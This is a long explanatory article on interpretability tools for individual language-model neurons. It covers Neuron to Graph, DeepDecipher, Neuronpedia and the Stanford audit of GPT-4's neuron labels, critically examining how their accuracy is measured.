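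Some neurons depend on distant words. Foote and colleagues describe one in layer 4 that needs the text "category: reptiles" close by and also depends on "idae", the end of names like Gekkonidae, at varying distances further back. The graph leaves out the distance, which they count as a strength, but the trie that makes the predictions can match "idae" only at distances it has stored.

### How well the graphs predict activations

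Foote and colleagues built a graph for every neuron in a six-layer model with 3,072 neurons per layer, or 18,432 neurons. This took about 48 hours on one Tesla T4, a modest graphics processor, or roughly nine seconds per neuron. They chose a model with an activation function called SoLU, which discourages many neurons in a layer from activating at once and so makes each neuron more likely to have a single meaning. They acknowledge that ordinary models would probably give worse results.

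For each neuron, "Neuron to Graph" took the top 20 passages from Neuroscope, built the graph from ten and tested it on the other ten. It counted the neuron as firing on a token if the activation was above half the neuron's maximum, and compared these firings with the graph's predictions.

Precision is the share of predicted firings that are real, and recall is the share of real firings that the graph predicts. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low:

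$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a neuron fires 10 times and its graph predicts 16 firings, 8 of them correctly, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.8 and F1 is about 0.62. These measures don't count the tokens where the graph correctly predicts no firing. In the earlier paper, graphs scored nearly 1.0 on tokens where the neuron didn't fire, but so would a graph that never predicted a firing.

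Foote and colleagues compared N2G with two simple baselines built from the same ten passages. The token lookup stores the highest activation for each token and ignores context. The n-gram lookup stores each token with the five before it, and all six have to match.

| Layer | N2G precision | N2G recall | N2G F1 | Token lookup F1 | N-gram lookup F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
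| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

(The F1 scores are averages over neurons, so they differ from what the average precision and recall would give.)

N2G has the best F1 in every layer. The token lookup catches slightly more firings than N2G, but its precision is only 0.45 in layer 0 and 0.20 in layer 5. The n-gram lookup is nearly always right when it predicts a firing, but it misses at least 74% of actual firings. N2G's patterns keep some context without requiring an exact match. This seems to help most in layer 1, where N2G's F1 is 0.21 higher than the token lookup's, compared with only 0.10 higher in the last two layers.

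By layer 5, about six in ten of the firings that N2G predicts don't happen. Foote and colleagues attribute the decline to neurons in later layers responding to more abstract things, which may also be why OpenAI's scores fell there. One layer 3 neuron, for example, responds to text about software licensing. Many different words can express an abstract idea like this, and ten passages will contain only some of them, which explains the lower recall.

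Neurons in later layers also need much more context to stay active, which Foote and colleagues found by removing context step by step for 100 neurons in each layer. N2G may be discarding some of the context these neurons depend on, which would help explain the lower precision. Pruning stops once the activation reaches half its original value, so anything responsible for the other half is lost. Replacing tokens one at a time also misses context that either of two tokens can supply. If a passage contains both "licence" and "copyright" and the neuron needs only one of them, replacing either one barely changes the activation. Both become wildcards, and the pattern matches text unrelated to licensing.

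### Why the test says little about ordinary text

The passages for building and testing a graph both come from the 20 that activate the neuron most, which makes the graph's precision look higher than it would on ordinary text. Each test passage has 1,024 tokens and contains one of the neuron's highest activations, so the neuron fires fairly often, perhaps on one token in 1,000. Suppose that it fires on only one token in 100,000 of ordinary text, and that on both kinds of text its graph catches 80% of the firings and raises a false alarm on one token in 10,000. A million tokens of top passages would then give 800 correct predictions and 100 false alarms, a precision of 0.89. A million tokens of ordinary text would give the same 100 false alarms but only 8 correct predictions, a precision of 0.07.

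The top passages also resemble each other, sometimes word for word. In layer 5, the n-gram lookup has a recall of 0.26, so on average about a quarter of the firings in the test passages come at the end of a six-token string that also appears in the passages used to build the graph. Foote and colleagues think the lookup improves in layer 5 because later neurons need longer, more specific contexts. Another possibility is that the top passages for these neurons contain a lot of boilerplate, such as licences. If so, some of N2G's successes may also come from repeated text.

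The test excludes weaker activations, so a neuron that reaches 40% of its maximum on a token counts as not firing. Foote and colleagues list this exclusion as a limitation in their earlier paper. It could be a serious gap if the highest activations account for very little of a neuron's causal effect, as Oikarinen and Weng found in image models.

A later OpenAI paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), used fairer samples when it applied an improved N2G to SAE features. It built each feature's graph from up to 16 random activations and measured recall on another 16. In the paper's examples, the patterns for one feature had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while those for another had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

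Neither the algorithm nor the original test uses the neuron's output weights, so a graph, like the label "periods", can't show how the neuron affects the model's output.

### Searching and comparing neurons

OpenAI's explanations are awkward to search for neurons that respond to, say, Python import statements, because one explanation might mention "imports", another "module loading" and a third just "code". With N2G's graphs, you can search for the tokens themselves and specify whether a token should activate the neuron or be part of the context. Searching the original passages for a context word works badly because most words in a 1,024-token passage have nothing to do with the neuron. DeepDecipher later put this kind of search on a website.

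Foote and colleagues used the search to find neurons that respond to import statements in Go and Python. One of them, in layer 4, responds to imports of popular Python packages. They think N2G works best on neurons that respond to structure rather than meaning, which would make it useful for models that write code.

They also searched for graphs in which the same token appears both as context and as an activating token, and found many neurons that respond to repetition. One activates on many different, seemingly unrelated tokens, as long as they belong to a repeating sequence such as "ab...ab". A person reading its top passages one by one could easily have missed the connection.

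Foote and colleagues say that this appears to be an in-context learning neuron, one that helps the model use earlier parts of a prompt to predict later parts. They compare it to induction heads, parts of the attention layers that help the model continue repeated sequences, for example by making "c" more likely after "ab" if "abc" appeared earlier in the prompt. The graph is good evidence that the neuron activates on repetition, but not that it helps the model continue the sequence. To test that, you could ablate the neuron and see whether "c" becomes less likely.

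Graphs are also easy to compare. Foote and colleagues checked every pair of neurons in the model, about 170 million pairs, and found 60 in which both the activating tokens and the context tokens overlapped by more than 90%. A neuron in layer 1 and another in layer 4 had identical graphs. The researchers suggest the duplicates might result from superposition or from dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons and so favors models with redundant ones.

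The overlap measure is fairly crude because it compares the two sets of tokens separately. If one neuron activates on "everyone except" and "nothing but", and another on "everyone but" and "nothing except", their graphs would overlap completely, even though the neurons never activate on the same phrase.

Even a perfect match between the two neurons' graphs would cover only what activates them, not what effects they have. Foote and colleagues describe the layer 1 and layer 4 neurons as having "identical behaviour", but only the layer 1 neuron writes to the residual stream early enough for layers 2 and 3 to use its output. The two neurons may also write completely different vectors. This is a problem for one of the uses that Foote and colleagues propose, finding all the neurons behind an unwanted behaviour such as toxic output and ablating them together. Matching graphs could produce a list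 of candidates, but some of them might respond to toxic text without making the model write any.

Graphs have a clearer advantage over one-sentence explanations when a neuron has several triggers. One neuron's graph had three disconnected parts, for a Dutch phrase containing "de betrokken", the English phrase "a fun, over the top" and the Swedish phrase "kollegers berättigade". However, disconnected parts don't prove that a neuron is polysemantic. The graph of a neuron for dogs could have separate parts for "dog" and the German "Hund", because N2G can't detect that the words mean the same thing.

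### What token patterns can't express

N2G matches exact tokens, so it can list colours but can't express the concept of a colour. If "red", "blue" and "green" are in the trie and "turquoise" isn't, N2G predicts an activation of 0 for "turquoise". DistilBERT's substitutions help with the context words, but only by adding more tokens to the list. The graph for the repetition neuron is also a list of particular tokens, and the researchers, not N2G, worked out that the neuron responds to repetition in general. N2G would predict no activation for a repeated sequence of tokens that aren't in the graph.

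Foote and colleagues suggest matching concepts instead of exact tokens by using token embeddings, which are vectors that are close together for related words. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces a small formal language for writing patterns. A pattern can include an exact string, any form of a word, or any member of a category such as colours, and can require a topic such as politics.

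GPT-4o-mini wrote these descriptions for SAE features in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They were about as accurate as descriptions in ordinary sentences, and more consistent. Given different samples of text for the same GPT-2 feature, the method produced identical descriptions 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for a method based on OpenAI's prompt. Descriptions of features in later layers relied more on categories, which fits Foote and colleagues' explanation for N2G's declining scores.

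The drawback is that, unlike with N2G, it can be unclear whether a pattern matches. A simple program can't run these patterns, because someone or something has to decide what belongs in a category. Boggust and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates on famous musicians such as Taylor Swift. Its description is the category "musician", which wrongly suggests that the feature would also activate on "guitarist".

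N2G also cannot record that a word prevents a neuron from activating. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) found many such cases among SAE features of GPT-2 Small's attention layers. One feature activates near the end of web addresses, but less strongly if "twitter" appears in the text. Over a quarter of the features had a rule of this kind, even in the first layer. Other features depend on counts, such as one that activates more strongly when "games" appears several times.

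These are attention features rather than neurons, but MLP neurons read from the same residual stream and could easily follow similar rules. N2G would probably miss them because top passages seldom contain a word that weakens the activation. Even if one did, the importance formula would give that word a negative score, and N2G would turn it into a wildcard. For example, if replacing "twitter" raised the activation from 4 to 6, its importance would be 1 − 6/4 = −0.5.

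Foote and colleagues state that N2G works with more common activation functions as well as SoLU, and researchers have since used it on SAE features from several other models. A survey article, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), is therefore wrong to say that it works only for SoLU models. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, applied N2G to features that each describe a whole step in a model's reasoning. On grade-school maths problems, N2G's F1 was 0.79 with their best settings. It fell to 0.53 when they limited the features' total activation more tightly, which they believe forced several concepts into each feature. They then had Gemini 3 Pro turn the patterns into labels of three to six words.

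Gao and colleagues chose N2G mainly because it needs little compute. To measure precision, you have to predict activations on a lot of text where the feature is inactive, and doing that with GPT-4 takes an extremely large amount of compute. They found that N2G captured only "very simple patterns", but it needed little enough compute for an experiment on the model's output. They replaced the real activations of SAE features in GPT-2 Small with N2G's predictions and measured how well the model still predicted the next token. It did better than it would have with explanations based only on pairs of adjacent tokens. As with OpenAI's ablation score, though, the patterns could do well on this test without describing the features' effects.

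## DeepDecipher as a browser for neuron data

In mid-2023, information about individual neurons was spread across three sources. Neuroscope showed the passages that activate a neuron most, OpenAI provided GPT-4's explanation of it, and Neuron to Graph (N2G) could supply token patterns. Each covered different models in a different format. Garde and colleagues combined all three on one website, DeepDecipher, which they presented that year at a workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS.

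DeepDecipher introduces no new way of explaining neurons, as its paper acknowledges, so its explanations are no better or worse than those it copies. It adds a search function and an API that lets other programs request the data directly. Neuroscope offered only web pages, which are awkward for a program to read.

Downloading neuron explanations from DeepDecipher takes much less work than generating them again. Garde and colleagues measured about 384 requests per second for GPT-4's explanations, though the speed depends mostly on the user's connection. At that rate, a program could download an explanation of every neuron in GPT-2 XL in about 13 minutes. Generating those explanations required giving GPT-4 hundreds of millions of tokens.

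### What the site holds on each neuron

A request to the API is a path that specifies the model, type of data, layer and neuron. For example, `/api/solu-8l/neuroscope/7/1423` requests the Neuroscope data on neuron 1423 in the last layer of an eight-layer SoLU model (layer numbers start from 0). The server returns the neuron's top passages, already split into tokens, in JSON, a text format that most programming languages can read. Replacing `neuroscope` with `neuron2graph` requests the token patterns, and `all` requests everything the site has on the neuron.

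How much it has depends on the model. The README of DeepDecipher, the introductory page of its code, lists 25 models with about 1.1 million neurons between them. Eighteen are small research models, four are versions of GPT-2 and three belong to a family called Pythia. When the paper came out, the data covered them very unevenly:

| Data | Models | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroscope passages | All 25 | About 1,112,000 |
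| GPT-4 explanations and scores | GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL | 344,064 |
| N2G graphs | One six-layer SoLU model, `solu-6l-pile` | 18,432 |

No model had both graphs and GPT-4 explanations, so users could not compare the two for the same neuron, although a site like this seems made for that comparison. The README shows a sample reply for a GPT-2 XL neuron with a graph score of 0.56 and a GPT-4 score of 0.43, but it is probably a mock-up, because Garde and colleagues list no graphs for GPT-2 XL. They planned to add graphs for all the models "very soon".

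### Counting the neurons that match a word

The search finds neurons whose N2G graphs contain a given token. With the prefix `any:`, it includes every match, whether the token activates the neuron or only provides context. Searching for "the" this way returns 1,976 neurons, or 10.7% of the 18,432 in the model. "He" matches 254 neurons, "she" 126 and "dream" 4. The results list only each neuron's position, such as layer 2, neuron 1917, and not how strongly it responds.

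Garde and colleagues use neuron counts to draw conclusions about the model. They found seven neurons for "hello" and none for "hola", which they connect to the training data having been filtered for English. They also searched for emotions and found 20 neurons for "love", 9 for "happy", 5 for "sad", 3 for "hate" and none for "morose".

The zeros are weak evidence because they may result from tokenization. The search matches single tokens, so if the model's tokenizer splits "hola" into "h" and "ola", no graph can contain "hola", however many neurons respond to it. The same is true of "morose" if the tokenizer splits it.

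Even if "hola" is a single token, a search can miss neurons that respond to it, because N2G builds each graph from at most 20 top passages and takes only one activating token from each. Suppose that a neuron responds to greetings in many languages and that "hola" accounts for one in 50 of its strongest activations. If the 20 passages were a random sample of those activations, there would be a 67% chance that none of them peaked on "hola", and the neuron would then be missing from the search results. A neuron that responded mainly to "hola" would be much harder to miss, so if the word is a single token, an empty search result is some evidence that no such neuron exists. It isn't proof, because Foote and colleagues found that graphs miss many firings even in top passages.

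English filtering doesn't convincingly explain the missing "hola" either. Foote and colleagues' graph with Dutch and Swedish phrases comes from the same model, so the filter evidently let some foreign text through.

A search that returns matches is better evidence than one that returns none. N2G adds a token to a neuron's graph only after running the model on text containing it and finding a high activation, so the neuron responds to the token in at least one context. The number of matches is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how many neurons respond to the token. It's still a poor measure of how many neurons are about a word, especially a common one. For example, a search for "the" could match the neuron that activates on "a fun, over the top", even though that neuron isn't about "the".

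Common words also have more chances to appear in top passages. "He" has twice as many matches as "she", but that could be because the training text contains "he" more often. To find out whether the model treats the two words differently, you'd want to adjust for their frequency and check how many neurons appear in both lists. The overlap is easy to check because the API returns the neurons, not just a total.

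Garde and colleagues treat the emotion counts as a proxy for how specifically the model represents emotions, and say the counts corroborate benchmarks of emotional intelligence in language models. This reads too much into the counts. "Love" is a common word with many uses that have little to do with the emotion, as in "I'd love to help". A neuron like the one on Neuroscope that fires on "the" after "love" would count towards the total. A model could also distinguish sadness from grief very well using few neurons, or badly using many.

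### The eight "apple" neurons

The most informative search in the paper is for "apple", because Garde and colleagues also read the graphs. They judged that five of the eight matching neurons concern the company, two concern the fruit, and one is ambiguous. The search ignores capitalization, so the count alone could not have separated the two meanings.

This is decent evidence that some neurons respond to "apple" only in certain contexts, but it does not show that those neurons produce the distinction between the two meanings. An earlier attention layer could have used "iPhone" to mark the text as being about the company, with the five neurons only responding to the result. The five-to-two split also does not show that the model devotes more capacity to the company, because eight neurons is a tiny sample and web text may well mention the company more often.

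The graphs also don't show how the neurons affect the rest of the model. To find out, you could ablate the five company neurons and check whether the model becomes worse at continuing sentences about Apple's products but not at continuing recipes for apple pie. You can use DeepDecipher to choose which neurons to ablate, but you would need to run the model yourself.

DeepDecipher also suggests similar neurons, based on the overlap between the tokens in their graphs. Garde and colleagues define the score as the "two-way maximum proportion" of overlapping tokens. If that means the larger of the two proportions, a neuron with a small graph will often look more similar to others than it is. Suppose one graph contains only "red" and "apple", and another contains those two words and 38 others. All of the first graph's tokens are in the second, so the score would be 1, the maximum, even though 95%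 of the second graph's tokens are not in the first.

### What its creators hadn't tested

Garde and colleagues acknowledge that all three kinds of data are based on top-activating examples, so it is risky to treat agreement between them as confirmation. If a neuron's top 20 passages are all about baseball, the passages, the graph and the GPT-4 explanation could all point to baseball even if the neuron usually does something else.

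They also say that they had hardly tested whether the site is useful in practice, for lack of time. Even so, the paper suggests ambitious uses for tools like DeepDecipher, which could help engineers prepare for the EU's AI Act and let developers show users explanations of the neurons involved in what an AI system does.

The second of these uses would require knowing which neurons were involved, and DeepDecipher has no data on that. Its README has a list of ideas for future data, which includes "How much does this neuron affect the output" and recording which tokens the neuron passes to the residual stream, both marked with a question mark.

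These were still ideas in June 2024, and the project seems to have been inactive since. It is unclear whether the website is still running. The code includes instructions for running a copy locally, which Garde and colleagues present as a way to use DeepDecipher with private models. However, a company would first have to generate the passages, graphs or explanations for its own model.

### Neuronpedia and testing on new text

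Neuronpedia has lasted better than DeepDecipher. According to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025), it began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for GPT-2 Small's neurons, using data from OpenAI and Neuroscope, two of DeepDecipher's three sources. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, initially made it a game in which players wrote explanations of neurons. They contributed over 10,000, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. Neuronpedia used OpenAI's own scoring method, under which most of GPT-4's explanations scored low, so beating GPT-4 may not have been very hard.

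In early 2024, Lin dropped the game and turned the site towards researchers, most of whom were by then more interested in SAE features. Interest in neurons has recently revived. In November 2026, Neuronpedia announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, 8.6 million neurons from nine models, nearly eight times as many as DeepDecipher covered, along with 1.3 million explanations from the community. Even if each explanation describes a different neuron, about 85% of the neurons don't have one.

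The biggest difference from DeepDecipher is that Neuronpedia runs the models, so a visitor can type in new text and see how a neuron or feature responds. Neuronpedia added this for SAE features because top examples "can be misleading".

Neuronpedia also has a search that runs a visitor's text through a model and ranks the units that activate most. This works much better for "hola" than searching stored patterns, because it can find a neuron even if the word is in none of that neuron's top passages. It also works when the tokenizer splits the word. But it can't be used to check the model that Garde and colleagues searched, because GPT-2 Small is the only one of DeepDecipher's 25 models on Neuronpedia's current list.

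Live testing is most useful when labels conflict. For neuron 1700 in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, Neuronpedia lists six labels from users and one from GPT-4 Turbo, none of which has a score. One user thought the neuron responds to the words "deep", "web" or "roads", and another proposed "climbing or digging deep into something; tangled web of something". GPT-4 Turbo's label is about locations and objects in a landscape.

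A visitor could test "a tangled web of lies", which fits both users' labels but not GPT-4 Turbo's, and "a cottage beside the lake", which fits only GPT-4 Turbo's. If the neuron activates on the first and not on the second, that is evidence against GPT-4 Turbo's landscape label. Two sentences can't prove the other labels right, though, and the method depends on somebody thinking of the right sentences to try. The page also has a button for generating a new label with a newer model, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, but without a score, a visitor can't tell whether this eighth label is more accurate than the other seven.

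Some of the labels on the site use evidence about outputs. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* labelling method, based on one of Anthropic's, gives the explainer a 24-token excerpt around each peak activation and the ten tokens that the unit promotes most. The list of promoted tokens covers only the unit's direct effect on the next token, and a short label may not make clear whether it describes the unit's inputs, its outputs or both.

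Neuronpedia's steering tool tests a unit's effect on the output more directly, by letting visitors change the unit's activation and read the result. *Neuron Persona Library*, a separate website, applies this kind of test to each of the 442,368 neurons in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, pushing the neuron up and then down and asking the model "Who are you?" each time. In 3.9% of the replies, the answer was someone or something other than an AI, such as "I am a smallpox virus" when one layer 7 neuron was pushed up.

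That reply is hard to interpret. The first push adds a vector 1.25 times as long as the model's typical internal state at that layer, and the creators reduce it only if the reply is incoherent. Ordinary text may never activate the neuron nearly that strongly, and the library doesn't show which texts activate it. The creators also note that they used only one prompt. A neuron that helps the model close brackets in code could easily seem to do nothing when the prompt is "Who are you?"

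## The Stanford audit of OpenAI's explanations

About 1,700 of OpenAI's labels scored at least 0.8. In 2023, five researchers at Stanford University, including Jing Huang, Atticus Geiger and Christopher Potts, checked these labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They tested whether a neuron activates on exactly the text that its label describes, and whether the model uses the neuron to represent the concept in the label. The labels did badly on both tests, even though their high scores make them look safe to use without further checks.

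Two members of OpenAI's team, William Saunders and Henk Tillman, discussed the test design with Huang and colleagues. Huang and colleagues think the labels can be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but they worry that people will use them to make decisions, such as which neurons to edit.

### Turning a label into a test

A label like "years between 2000 and 2003" has to become something a program can check. Huang and colleagues treat it as a set of strings, which includes "2000" and "2001" but also "the year before 2002" and endless other ways of naming the same years. In practice they use a short list. If $S$ is the set of strings that fit the label and $a(q)$ is the neuron's activation on a string $q$, the label is correct when, for every string in the test,

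$$a(q) > 0 \iff q \in S$$

If the string has several tokens, the highest activation counts.

A neuron may fail to activate on a string that fits its label, or it may activate on one that doesn't. The researchers randomly selected 300 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8 and built separate test sentences for each kind of error. To find strings that fit the label but don't activate the neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and write a sentence around each one. To find strings that activate the neuron but don't fit the label, they searched a large text collection for strings that activate the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 which of them fit the label.

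Huang and colleagues therefore used GPT-3.5 only to interpret the labels. The activations came from GPT-2 XL itself, so no simulator was involved. GPT-3.5 is unreliable on labels about spelling because it processes tokens, not letters, so they used a simple program for those. They also checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and discarded the wrong and ambiguous ones.

Precision and recall mean the same here as for N2G's graphs, with every string that fits the label counting as a predicted firing.

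### How often the labels were wrong

The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall was 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56. On average, a neuron failed to activate on more than a third of the strings its label covered, and the label covered only half of the strings that activated the neuron.

Here are some of the errors, with each row describing one neuron:

| Label | Activates, as the label predicts | Should activate but doesn't | Activates but shouldn't |
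|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | A class every Wednesday | "Thursday" | A sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence |
| Four-digit years | "1959" | "2003" | A sentence about revamping a website |
| Color-related words | A sky in violet and pink | "magenta" | A sentence about opening a bakery |
| Reflexive pronouns | "themselves" | "herself" | A sentence about a doorknob |

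Another neuron has a label that begins "the word 'most'". It activates on the word in "for most people" but not in "the most talented artist", so even a label that names an exact word can be wrong about when the neuron responds to it. Still, labels about the form of words were more precise than the rest (0.78 compared with 0.62).

Some errors have a pattern that a better label could have captured. One neuron labelled "days of the week" also activates on "Google" and "Facebook" when they follow "on", and it ignores days that don't follow "on". It seems to respond to something like "on" plus a name. (The neuron in the table activates on "every Wednesday", so either this is a different neuron with the same label or the rule has exceptions.)

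Huang and colleagues read 100 labels whose neurons had activated on something unexpected. In at least six cases, the neuron was responding to the opposite of what the label described. A neuron labelled with the word "below" also activated on "above". For a neuron labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", the researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the adjective, such as a "negligible" or a "drastic" impact on the economy. The neuron's activations had a similar distribution in both versions. It probably responds to the size of a change, but GPT-4 described only small changes.

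In most cases, though, the unexpected strings were unrelated to the label but had something in common with each other, as you'd expect of polysemantic neurons.

Every label in the audit's sample had an OpenAI score between 0.8 and 1. Within that range, the score's correlation with F1 was about −0.1, so a higher score is no reason to trust a label more. Correlations over such a narrow range are usually weak, so a label scoring 0.9 may still be better than one scoring 0.1.

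### Whether a threshold of zero is fair

The test counts any activation above zero, however small. This is arguably too strict, because a neuron that reaches 5 on "Wednesday" might reach 0.1 on "doorknob" without it meaning anything. GPT-4 also could not have mentioned the doorknob, because OpenAI's 0-to-10 scale turns an activation that small into 0.

But the low threshold also helps the labels. If the same neuron reaches only 0.2 on "Tuesday", the test counts that as a success. With a threshold of 1, "doorknob" would no longer count as an error, but "Tuesday" would. A higher threshold can only lower precision, because fewer of the strings that fit the label would count as activating the neuron. So the low threshold could explain the recall of 0.50 but not the precision of 0.64.

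Huang and colleagues also repeated the test with a separate threshold for each neuron. They trained a linear probe, which multiplies the activation by one number and adds another, to predict whether a string fits the label. With one neuron, this amounts to choosing the best threshold and allowing for neurons that activate less on strings that fit the label. F1 rose only from 0.56 to 0.60, so the threshold was probably not the main problem.

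The probe can also combine several neurons. The researchers gave it those whose labels were closest in meaning to the one under test, and for comparison they gave it neurons picked at random:

| Neurons | F1, random neurons | F1, neurons chosen by label |
|---|---|---|
| 1, without a probe | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The zero in the top row means that a random neuron almost never activates on strings that fit another neuron's label, so the labels' 0.56 is far better than chance. The zero also suggests that activations above zero are fairly rare, which makes the threshold look more reasonable.

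The bottom row is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues think the gap narrows because the first few neurons already include most of the relevant ones. However, a high F1 is easy to get on a test like this. If half the test strings fit the label, a probe that answered yes to everything would have an F1 of 0.67. The 16 random neurons scored 0.69, so it isn't clear that either group tells you much about the concept.

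### How a label can score 0.8 and still be wrong

Huang and colleagues explain the gap between OpenAI's scores and their own with the example of an imaginary neuron that activates only on "2000". Its label is "years 2000 and 2001", so half of the label's predictions are false.

OpenAI's score uses ten passages, five that activate the neuron most and five random ones. The simulator does well on the top passages because they all contain "2000". Its mistake shows up only if a passage contains "2001". If a share $p$ of all passages contain it, the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is

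$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

With $p$ at 0.1%, this is about 0.5%, so the bad label would get a perfect score 199 times out of 200. The audit takes its test strings from the label, so about half of them would be "2001", and precision would be 0.5.

The argument ignores the top passages, and text that mentions 2000 quite often mentions 2001 as well. But a single false activation barely lowers the score. If each passage has 64 tokens, the neuron activates equally strongly once in each of the top five, and the simulator predicts all of this correctly but adds one false activation on "2001", the correlation is still about 0.91. It would take three false activations to bring the score below 0.8.

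*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* later measured this weakness on neurons in both image and language models. The researchers took a correct description and added wrong inputs at random until it covered twice as many inputs as it should. The correlation score fell for 99.9% of neurons on an ordinary sample, but for only 60% on a top-and-random sample like OpenAI's. They say this explains the audit's findings. F1 passed their checks, which gives some support to the audit's choice of measure, but they also found it hard to pick one activation threshold that suits every neuron.

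In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI agreed that the score "disproportionately depends on recall". They expect the problem to get worse as SAE features become more specific, because an over-broad label then covers more text that doesn't activate the feature.

None of this explains the low recall, since a score that depends on recall should have favored labels that cover most of a neuron's triggers. The likely reason is that OpenAI measured recall on too little text. If a neuron responds most strongly to years and more weakly to website names, the top five passages will all contain years, and the five random ones will probably contain neither. The audit searched a large corpus for anything that activates the neuron, so it would find the website names too.

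A simulator can also raise its score on a top-and-random sample by telling the top passages from the random ones. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, measured this effect on 400 neurons from OpenAI's release. The files list each neuron's five top passages first. A rule that predicts activity everywhere in those five and nowhere else, without using the label, has an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator, which was given the label. Chen came up with the rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 didn't have access to the order of the passages, so this isn't evidence that GPT-4 used this shortcut.

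The labels do contain some information. When Chen used Jev, a newer commercial model, to simulate the same neurons, it averaged 0.197 with the right labels and 0.017 with labels shuffled between neurons. A score of 0.8 is also hard to reach just by picking out the passages that activate a neuron. A predictor given the true average activation of every passage, but nothing about individual tokens, averages only 0.288. The 300 labels in the audit must therefore mostly have been good at predicting activations on individual tokens in the passages OpenAI used, though they failed on other text.

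### Swapping a neuron's activation between two prompts

A neuron can carry information that the model never uses. For example, an observer might be able to infer which year a sentence mentions from the activation of a "years" neuron, while the rest of the model gets the year from somewhere else. Huang and colleagues therefore treat each label as a claim about cause and effect and test it with interchange interventions.

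Given the prompt "The year after Y is", GPT-2 XL should answer 2024 if Y is 2023 and 2001 if Y is 2000. To test a "years" neuron, you first run the model on the prompt with 2000 and save the neuron's activation. Then you run it on the prompt with 2023, but replace only that neuron's activation with the saved one. If the model relies on this neuron for the year, it should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the model doesn't rely on the neuron for the year, at least for this task.

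In symbols, let $s$ be the source prompt, which supplies the activation, and $b$ the base prompt, which receives it. $M(s)$ is the model's run on the source, $z$ is the neuron's activation in that run, $M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)$ is the run on the base with the neuron set to $z$, and $\tau$ reads off the model's answer. The label passes if, for every pair of prompts,

$$\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

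The percentage of pairs for which this holds is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The interchange is a more demanding test than ablation because it has to produce one particular wrong answer. Ablating the neuron might make the model less sure of 2024 or make it answer with nonsense, and either would show that the neuron has some effect. The interchange also tests something that OpenAI's ablation score can't, because the right answer depends on the concept in the label. Even a label that accurately predicts a neuron's activations fails unless the model uses those activations to represent the concept.

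The same method works for groups of neurons. You copy all their activations from one prompt to the other at once. Huang and colleagues mostly tested groups, partly because earlier work had suggested that MLP layers spread each concept over many neurons. They picked six concepts that together cover about 80,000 of GPT-4's labels, or 27% of the total, and wrote two tasks for each:

| Concept | Share of all labels | Tasks |
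|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Convert miles to kilometres; say whether one year came before or after another |
| Verbs | 9% | Put a verb in the past tense; tell whether it needs an object |
| Locations | 4% | Name a country's capital; name the city where a landmark is |
| Names of people | 1% | Choose "he" or "she"; recall a politician's office |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Choose a verb tense to fit "last night"; name the next day of the week |
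| Plurals | 0.1% | Choose a verb to match a noun; choose a pronoun to match it |

Each task used at least 30 words or phrases, paired at random to make 256 pairs of prompts. GPT-2 XL could already do the tasks, so a lack of ability couldn't explain a failure to produce the expected answer. In the first 24 layers, the researchers swapped activations at the word itself, such as "Canada" in a prompt about capitals. In later layers, they swapped them at the last token, since the model has usually moved the information there by then.

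### GPT-4's labels compared with chance

To test whether GPT-4's explanations can be used to find the right neurons, Huang and colleagues ranked the neurons by how well the explanations tied them to the concept, swapped the top K percent and measured the accuracy. They varied K from 1 to 100. The top 1% of a layer in GPT-2 XL is 64 neurons.

They compared this ranking with a random one and with one based on measured activations instead of labels. The activation-based ranking put neurons higher if they activated strongly on words for the concept and weakly on the other words in the test prompts.

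On most tasks, neurons chosen using GPT-4's labels did about as well as neurons chosen at random. Numbers were the only exception, and even there the labels did far worse than measured activations. Huang and colleagues point out that using the labels to decide which weights to edit would work about as well as picking neurons at random.

Measured activations did much better than the labels on every task. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons ranked highest using measured activations accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. This ranking used only information about what activates the neurons, so such information can help find neurons that affect the output if it's accurate, but GPT-4's labels had lost too much of it.

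The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the activation ranking used the words in the test prompts themselves, while GPT-4 had to write its labels from five passages of web text without knowing what would be tested. In the first layer, the model has also hardly processed the word "Canada", so copying over the neurons that respond most distinctively to "France" is close to replacing one word with the other. It isn't very surprising that the model then answers "Paris", and this doesn't show that the neurons do anything specific to countries or capitals.

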